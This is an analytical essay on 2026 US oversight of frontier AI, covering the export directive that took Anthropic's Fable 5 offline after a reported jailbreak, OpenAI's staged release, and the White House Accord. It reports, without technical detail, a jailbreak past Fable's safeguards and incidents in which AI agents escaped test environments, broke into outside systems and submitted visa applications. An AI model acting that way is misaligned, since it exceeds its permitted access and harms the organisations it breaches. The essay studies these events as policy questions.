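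On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which anyone could use, was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards against helping hackers. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the date several times and nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). In iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

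Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

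An administration official said that he and his colleagues spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source disputed this, saying that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Anthropic left them up. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

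### How a rule about foreigners reached Americans

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not order the company to stop serving Americans.

The restriction applied inside the United States because of a rule on *deemed exports*. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the law may treat this as an export to that person's home country. A licence therefore had to cover a French engineer in San Francisco and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as a customer in Paris.

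According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The directive took effect immediately, so Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. A supplier with a few hundred business customers might have asked each for a list of staff, but Anthropic had offered Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

This was the most effective use of borrowed authority. No statute let Lutnick recall an AI model from the American market, but he could make it illegal to serve some users, and Anthropic could not separate those users from the rest.

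### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the bureau that ran the encryption bargain of 1996, administers the export rules. It can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a new licence requirement on that company alone. Lutnick's directive was one of these letters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions he cited.

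- A regulation on military intelligence, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, restricts exports that would help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Part of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The regulation was an odd fit, because it concerns particular countries and Lutnick applied the restriction to foreign nationals from everywhere, including close allies.

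More fundamentally, it is unclear whether a person who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received an export. A deemed export requires the company to have "released" technology or source code to the foreigner, and a Fable user never sees the model's code or weights. The bureau has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

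The government's best reply is that access might eventually give away much of what the model can do through *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But engineers can similarly sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the export rules still do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The government has a much stronger case on Anthropic employees who handle the model's weights, because the weights themselves are the technology.

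The Biden administration had written a clearer rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but Trump's officials rescinded it in May 2025. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, said the directive appeared to be a significant new use of export powers.

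Anthropic obeyed the controls and negotiated. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so a court probably had little left to stop. Anthropic could have sued too, and courts can rule quickly. In its dispute with the Pentagon, it had won a first ruling within 17 days. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that had helped Anthropic in San Francisco. Anthropic would have had to show that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the statute or violated the Constitution. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second lawsuit against the government would have been awkward to explain to investors while its best product was unavailable.

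### The two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June. He wrote that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when he refused, they "reluctantly" issued the directive. Sacks thought Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, which was inconsistent with its reputation and its own warnings about Mythos. He denied any connection with the company's earlier disputes with the government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) sets out his account.

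Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor and that officials had described it only verbally. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledged that probably no developer could make a model immune to jailbreaks. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one particular behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and said testers had found no universal jailbreaks in Fable. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

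In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to act, and the company kept the models available until the directive came. The accounts differ on how much time and information Anthropic had and on how dangerous the weakness was.

Anthropic has the better evidence about the danger. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including some from competitors, could identify the same software flaws as the reported technique. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking for the restrictions to end.

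The company that ran these tests had a great deal to lose, and it tested only the technique that Amazon had reported. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the strongest case for the government. Anthropic had itself judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public, so Fable might carry much the same risk if people could easily get past its safeguards. On the afternoon of 12 June, officials could not be sure that the weakness would stay narrow.

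That would justify a short precautionary pause better than 18 days of controls. A person familiar with the matter told the news site Semafor that the White House also acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had got into Mythos. Anthropic said that nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. If this suspicion was a reason for the directive, repairing Fable's safeguards would have done little to address it, and Anthropic could not have answered a concern that officials had not mentioned.

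### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which AI security experts said no company knew how to build. By 16 June the talks had stalled.

Anthropic then trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. It said the classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. It also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If Anthropic reported CAISI's view of the old safeguards correctly, that view casts doubt on officials' earlier statements that Fable was unsafe.

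Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned while Fable stayed offline. This made sense if officials cared most about who was using the model. It also helped the government, because American organisations had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems and were more exposed without it.

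On 30 June Lutnick removed the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

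Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

- It would give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, before broad release.
- It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
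- It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They proposed to score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak Amazon reported would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have prevented much of the argument in June.

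Most of this demanded little of Anthropic, which had been sharing models with government testers for nearly two years. It did not promise to wait for anyone's approval, and it set no minimum testing period. The burden of complying, C in the rule C ≤ B + pL, was small compared with losing its best model for another week.

The commitments were still firmer than those companies made at the White House in 2023, because Lutnick had a penalty ready. The penalty's force depends on Anthropic's inability to tell foreign customers from American ones. If the company learns to check nationality, it would lose only its foreign customers under a second directive, and officials would have less leverage.

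### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Neither office can license or forbid a model. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and the government was still building a process for testing such models.

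OpenAI had begun discussing the release with officials before the directive to Anthropic. On 24 June Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Altman told his staff about the limited release the same day. OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 partners on 26 June.

The Information reported that Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public account was milder. The company said it had shared the partners' names with the government, and according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), it said officials gave feedback on those names. The two accounts may differ little in practice, since OpenAI was unlikely to give the model to a customer that officials had objected to.

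CAISI tested GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's announcement gave no result that the model had to achieve before wider release. OpenAI reported that in its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three versions, found flaws in two web browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" level in its safety policy. It acknowledged that such tests could not cover every way people might use the model, and gave this as one reason for releasing it in phases.

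OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### Why OpenAI said yes

OpenAI complied, but it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that "this kind of government access process" should not become "the long-term default". It objected that the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems, though it called the limited preview the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

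The decision rule shows how a company could believe both things. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-week preview costs OpenAI $100 million, that goodwill and a say in the future testing process are worth $20 million, and that a directive like Anthropic's would cost it $400 million. The preview's net cost is then $80 million, which is 20% of the cost of a directive, so OpenAI should accept the preview if refusing would raise the chance of a directive by at least 20 percentage points.

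In May, a directive like that would have seemed very unlikely. If refusal raised the chance of one by 5 percentage points, the right-hand side of the rule would be 20 + 0.05 × 400 = 40, and OpenAI would launch as planned. By late June, OpenAI had watched officials, including Lutnick, shut down a competitor's model in an afternoon. If refusing the polite request from the two White House offices now raised the chance of a similar directive by 30 percentage points, the right-hand side would be 20 + 0.30 × 400 = 140, and OpenAI would wait.

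OpenAI also had less to lose than usual by waiting. When it agreed, Anthropic's best public model, Fable, was offline, so customers who could not get GPT-5.6 could not switch to Fable. Fable came back online on 1 July, eight days before OpenAI's general release.

OpenAI probably had reasons besides fear of a directive. It had started working with officials before Lutnick acted, it wanted to influence the process they were designing, and human testers were still looking for weaknesses in its safeguards. It might have chosen a short preview even without the request.

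The threat became explicit in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, appeared before a House committee. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order, according to S&P Global (2026). Regardless of what Trump wrote about licensing, companies have little choice about joining the voluntary scheme if they may face an export directive for skipping it.

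### An order and a request compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | About four hours between the 1 p.m. call and the directive, three days after release | At least two days before the preview, after earlier talks |
| Delay | 14 days until Lutnick cleared the first Mythos 5 users, 19 days until Fable 5 returned | 13 days between limited and general release |
| Public reasons | Sacks's posts, and a confidential letter that reporters obtained | An unnamed source's remark about "Mythos-like" capability |
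| What officials obtained | A repaired safeguard and promises about future models | A say over the first customers, and time for tests |
| Chance of appeal | A lawsuit on uncertain grounds | No formal decision to appeal against |

The delays were similar in length, even though OpenAI faced only a request. The disruption differed more, because businesses had already begun using Fable when it became unavailable, while almost nobody outside OpenAI had access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI also had at least two days' notice, which let it explain the plan to its staff and choose its partners.

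Officials explained themselves poorly in both cases. In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use or obtain the models. He did not explain how this might happen or what Anthropic could do to reduce the risk. OpenAI could at least discuss the government's concerns before it launched.

The directive was easier to contest because it was a written decision under named laws. Legion Legaltech could file a complaint about it within 11 days. By contrast, a business that officials kept off OpenAI's list would have had trouble proving that the officials, not OpenAI, had excluded it.

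Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Fortune that the United States had operated an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, called it a backdoor regime. Their main worry is favouritism, since officials with no published criteria can easily hold back one company and approve its competitor's release. The cases do not prove favouritism. Both leading companies had to stagger their releases within the same month, and officials used the same argument about Mythos-level capability for each. But they treated Anthropic more harshly, and nobody outside the government can check whether this was because of the jailbreak of its model or its bad relations with the administration.

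A defender of the officials could reply that they had no rules to follow, because these were the first models of their kind and the agencies were still writing the process. This excuses much of what they did in June, but it would be a weaker excuse after 1 August.

### From separate decisions to the August framework

No policy review of the kind Lilienthal wanted in 1950 took place in June. Kessler told Congress that the directive to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy Departments have a say in export licence applications, but the bureau does not need their formal agreement to send an "is informed" letter. Kessler said that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and that such assessments were CAISI's job, but he did not publish one showing what CAISI had concluded before 12 June.

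Responsibility kept moving between offices. Bessent took Jassy's call, Lutnick signed the directive, and the two White House technology offices approached OpenAI. If Anthropic's source was right that the government had approved Fable before its launch, one group of officials had cleared the model and another recalled it three days later. Lutnick may have had this in mind when he asked whether everyone had tested and approved GPT-5.6. His question suggests that coordination was improving but still depended on one cabinet member asking.

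The framework required by Executive Order 14409 was supposed to replace this. Officials finalised it in August, but CBS News reported in September that they had still not published it. The order does not require them to publish it, and the tests are classified.

Part of such a framework should be kept secret, because developers who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it, and the test questions might reveal what American intelligence agencies know about attacking computers. Neither reason applies to the basic procedure, so officials could publish who decides, how long each step takes, what happens when testers find a problem and how a company can respond. Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for something close to this in June, Anthropic for a transparent process set out in law and OpenAI for a repeatable one.

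Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether companies use the framework. Later models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon are the obvious candidates. To confirm that either went through it, outsiders would need to know that the NSA had designated the model as covered, when officials received it and how long they kept it. The order doesn't require the agencies or the developer to disclose any of this. A limited first release would not be enough evidence, since Anthropic released Mythos that way in April, before Trump had signed the order. A statement that the government had tested the model would not be enough either, because CAISI already had separate testing agreements with the companies.

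## The White House Accord and its follow-up, September to December 2026

The August framework deals with models nearly ready for release, but the incidents that caused the most alarm that summer happened during the companies' own tests. In July, OpenAI's *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in August and stopped training its most capable models in September.

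On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, companies would coordinate how fast they advanced, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also backed the call, while President Trump blamed "negative forces" for the worries, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

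Any real slowdown would have to come from the second step, because a company that slowed alone would lose customers to the others. The accord Trump and the companies signed 17 days later included a weaker version of the first step and nothing about the pace of development.

### One page and six signatures

Trump invited technology executives to lunch on 29 September, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, and he ordered agencies to adopt the term the same day. The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign. Both of their companies develop models and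 rent computing power to other developers, so the missing signatures leave a gap in the accord's coverage.

The longest published extracts are in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. They describe four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
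2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Banks and listed companies already use this structure. The principle, according to National Law Review, is that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work. The auditor and the board committee go beyond what companies promised the White House in 2023.

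The signatories chose mild language. They "believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and National Law Review paraphrases the four layers as things that companies "should" do. The firmest wording comes near the end, where the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Anyone who wants to hold a company to the Accord will have to rely on that phrase, because a company cannot breach a statement of belief.

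The Accord does not specify which auditors count as independent, what they must test or how much access they get. The company can choose and pay its own auditor, and it does not have to publish the results. There is no penalty for breaking a promise, and no federal agency has the job of checking. Directors must see that the company fixes any problems, but the Accord sets no deadline and does not require the company to hold back a model in the meantime, so a company could release a model the day after a bad audit and still claim to be complying.

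Signing therefore required little of the companies, so C was small in the rule C ≤ B + pL. They were already taking or had already promised some of the measures, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). They also got a public endorsement from a president who might otherwise have come under pressure to regulate them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A company can lose much less by delaying if its competitors delay too, but joint action is legally risky. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits claiming that companies coordinated to "pace" AI development. Trump's signature would not protect the companies, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' tacit approval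 does not exempt competitors from antitrust law. But the Defense Production Act lets the president set up voluntary agreements that give participants a defence against such suits. Officials could offer that protection if they wanted the companies to slow down together, and the companies would probably value it more than a grant.

### A task force with no budget

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the force has no statutory authority or budget and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its members include Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth, and the outside participants include David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

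Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises details of the charter obtained by The Wall Street Journal. Officials said the Force would leave industry with the main responsibility for managing risk. It will review the dangers of AI and how companies now report hacks and other incidents, and recommend how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force's report to Trump must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

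The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, as Gold first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). It did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It also planned a committee that would include the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission and coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection.

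That week the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force cannot fine anyone for reporting late, and its warning cited no law that required a report. But one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and another, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon under secretary who wrote the risk assessment used against Anthropic in March.

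Michael is also in charge of building the system laboratories will use to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Anthropic will therefore have to report its own failures to its opponent in a continuing lawsuit, and both Anthropic and OpenAI will be disclosing incidents to a body whose vice chairman is investigating them. They may follow the rules but describe each incident as narrowly as they can. In the 1970s, American pilots were similarly reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA collected their safety reports instead. The Force could likewise give the laboratories' reports to an office with no part in investigations or purchasing.

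Reporting could also become compulsory. The charter reportedly has the Force consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. If the Force recommends such a requirement, it will have used a voluntary process to prepare a binding rule, although only Congress could give that rule a general legal basis.

### When the 120 days end

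The charter gives the Force 120 days to report. Stan counts them from 15 October, when the charter was adopted, so the report would be due on 12 February 2027. If the count started with Trump's announcement on 4 October, it would be due on 1 February. The later date is more likely to be right, because the 120 days come from the charter and Trump's post set no timeline. The difference hardly matters, since officials can extend the Force's work or hand its functions to an agency.

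More importantly, neither the Accord nor the reported charter makes a company wait for the review before it trains or releases a model. This is a parallel review, like the one Truman ordered in 1950, and nobody appears to have proposed even a clause like Arneson's to the AI companies.

The companies therefore have no reason of their own to want the report on time. They may even prefer a delay, as long as officials answer calls for legislation by pointing to the ongoing review.

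### The deadlines of 3 December

On 5 October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that nothing released so far gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. The Force soon began to help with follow-up, however. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the Accord, and on 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories to set dates. CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement on what the companies agreed.

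| Layer of the Accord | Step agreed | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Board committee | Meet to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

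These dates are the main thing the Force has obtained so far, and they are useful. The Accord set no timetable, so a company could have stayed in compliance for years by saying it was still looking for an auditor. From January, a journalist or member of Congress can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

Oddly, a company must hire its auditor by 31 December but has another month to write the standards that the auditor will presumably check. Companies that want to look good in the first audit can write standards they already meet. The board committee has the same deadline as the standards, so it may have no audit report to read at its first meeting. It would then review whether the company has set up a process, and would learn little about how safe the models are.

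Auditors may be hard to find because few groups outside the companies can test a frontier model well, and a firm that audits accounts would need to hire specialists. A deadline 28 days after the meeting favours evaluators that already work with the companies. These evaluators can start quickly but may be reluctant to lose a client. California has just passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring, so a recognised standard may exist later, but the companies do not have to wait for it.

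At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Participants evidently also use the meetings to share information about new dangers, which requires no power to enforce the Accord.

### The trade commission and false promises

The Federal Trade Commission has the legal power the Force lacks. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the commission can demand documents and testimony from a company. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

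If a company told business customers next spring that an independent auditor checks its controls, when the auditor had never had access to the systems, it would probably mislead them. The Accord would help the commission prove that the claim was material, because the signatories declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. The commission would have a much weaker case against a company whose board committee failed to meet in January, because the company only said it would "aim to" hold the meeting and deceived nobody if it honestly tried.

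This power therefore makes some voluntary promises partly enforceable, but it lets the commission punish only false statements, not the development of dangerous models. A company can avoid the risk by promising less or by saying nothing about its audits. Penalties are also slow, because the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company later breaks it. Facebook came under such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

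Ferguson opened the commission's current investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group METR over agents that escaped their testing environments. In early October, Stan reported that formal demands were expected within weeks. METR is one of the few independent groups with experience evaluating frontier models. Including it in the investigation could make evaluators hesitate to take on the work the Accord needs, if an incident during a test can make them targets too.

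Ferguson was present when the companies signed the Accord. His presence in the Force makes its requests more persuasive, since a company under investigation has reason to please him, but it also makes them harder to defend. After *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, he would be wise to keep the investigation out of any conversation about what companies say or whom they do business with. Companies may also doubt that he would bring a case that reflected badly on the Accord, because he helps to lead a body that reports to a president who praised their "tremendous self-policing".

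Securities law adds some pressure on publicly traded companies, such as Google, Meta, Nvidia and, since November, Anthropic. If one of them told investors that it had working controls when its directors knew otherwise, regulators and shareholders could sue it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A frank general warning protects a company from some claims, but it does not excuse a false statement about a particular audit.

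### What counts as reasonable care

The Accord may also matter in lawsuits over harm caused by a model. A plaintiff claiming negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable. Six leading companies have now signed the Accord, which calls internal controls and outside audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". A hacked business could quote that statement against a developer that had no auditor. The argument might even apply to Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, because the Accord describes what "every company" is responsible for.

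Companies could use the same document in their defence by showing that they had all four layers in place. This would help them but not settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owner of two tugboats had not equipped them with working radios, so their captains missed the forecast of a storm that sank the barges they were towing. Few other tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

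If the company had no auditor, the plaintiff would also have to show that an audit would probably have prevented the harm. Courts are often unwilling to award damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money, as many victims of hacking have. The Accord as written is also too vague to show what a careful company would have done on a particular day.

The minimum standards due in January could add specifics. If a company writes that it will cut off an agent's internet access whenever a certain alarm sounds, and then ignores the alarm, a plaintiff can show a jury exactly which commitment it broke. That gives the company's lawyers good reason to keep the standards short and general. Lawsuits may therefore encourage companies to follow their standards but also to write less useful ones.

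### The chance of a law

In September, senators blocked a bill that would have required government review of frontier models. Congress has also been considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say contains many of the Accord's principles, including internal risk management and third-party evaluation. AI had become a volatile issue by the midterm elections of 3 November, partly because voters associated data centres with higher electricity bills.

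The elections are less likely to produce a statute than the public mood suggests. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Neither party has held two-thirds of the seats in both chambers since the 1960s, so a bill would need either Trump's agreement or support from both parties.

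A bill based on the Accord has the best chance of getting that agreement. Trump put his name to the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and he could present such a law as his achievement. The companies would probably prefer it to the mandatory review that the Senate blocked. That preference gives them some reason to keep their promises, since the new Congress will take its seats three days after the first deadline. Six named auditors would help the companies argue that a stricter law is unnecessary, much as compliance with the NIH guidelines helped biotechnology companies. A missed deadline would help supporters of a stricter law.

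Crowell & Moring mention state laws that already require companies to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and one in Illinois that requires safety audits. For a company that must obey those laws anyway, hiring an auditor for the Accord adds little cost. If such a company meets the federal deadline, it will be difficult to tell how much of its compliance is due to the Force.

### Who could check

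To verify the audits, a government would need people who can test models. CAISI has such people, but the Accord gives it no role in the audits, and it was poorly equipped to take on that work. In early 2025 it had far less money than its British counterpart. In late 2026 its director's post was vacant, and it was reporting to the White House informally.

Informal reporting can be fast, which helps when a model has just got loose in a network. But it depends on who responds, and an institution without a director would struggle to insist that everyone read its findings. If officials ignore a warning, there may be no document showing that they received it.

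CAISI could make the audits more credible without new legal power. It could publish a standard test procedure, compare auditors' results with its own on the same model, and tell the Force when the results differed. This would require staff and money, and a company would still have to agree to share the audit.

### Three positions on the Accord

Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that trust and innovation do not conflict. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, gave a better argument for the Accord. He told NEPM that it balances regulation with room to innovate, and that companies also need this room to invent better safety methods. The companies know their systems far better than officials, and a detailed rule written in 2026 could be obsolete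 within a year.

Clayton similarly expects AI companies and the government to develop ways of managing risk through dialogue. He compares this to how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, worked out risk models with the financial industry. The comparison supports his view less than it seems to, because those regulators also had statutes, inspectors and the power to punish the banks and brokers they consulted, and the firms knew this when they discussed their risk models.

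Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NEPM that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harms. Representative Lori Trahan criticised the Force for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or publicity.

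Pascal's point about the race is the strongest of these. The Accord calls for each company to examine itself but doesn't remove the reason it might hurry, which is that a competitor will release first. A statute could make all the companies wait at the same time, but a bad one could lock in the wrong tests, and none is available now. National Law Review suggests a compromise in which Congress would require effective controls, independent testing and reports to the board, while leaving most technical details to companies and evaluators. Such a law would stay useful longer than a list of required tests and would give regulators something to enforce. Its weakness, like the Accord's, is that it would depend heavily on how independent the auditors were.

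Trump is the most prominent opponent of conditions on development. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and argues that regulation would hold America back in its competition with China. Clayton made the underlying argument more carefully, saying that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make the country better able to deal with the dangers. This is a serious point about the danger from an adversary's models, but it does not apply to the summer's incidents, in which American companies lost control of their own agents. Being first does not help with that problem and may make it worse if companies cut their testing short.

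Trump's officials have not followed this principle consistently either. Lutnick took Fable 5 off the market in June with an export directive, and the Force's leaders now demand prompt reports and set deadlines. The administration objects to conditions written into law but is fairly willing to impose them by other means.

### Effective, verifiable, monitorable, enforceable

A former foreign-investment official has proposed judging agreements with AI companies by whether they are effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A 2018 law requires the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to consider much the same questions before it accepts a foreign buyer's promises. The test is useful for AI agreements because CFIUS also negotiates with companies that know more about their own business than the government does.

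The Accord could be partly effective. It addresses the summer's incidents, since its first layer specifically covers models that hack into other systems. But the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. An internal team would not have helped much if managers were ignoring it. A committee of independent directors might have helped, provided that the warnings reached it and it was willing to delay a product.

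Outsiders will be able to verify that an auditor and a committee exist, but not what the auditor found, because the companies can keep the reports private. Publishing a short summary with the auditor's name, the systems it examined and the number of serious problems still open would answer most of this objection and reveal few secrets.

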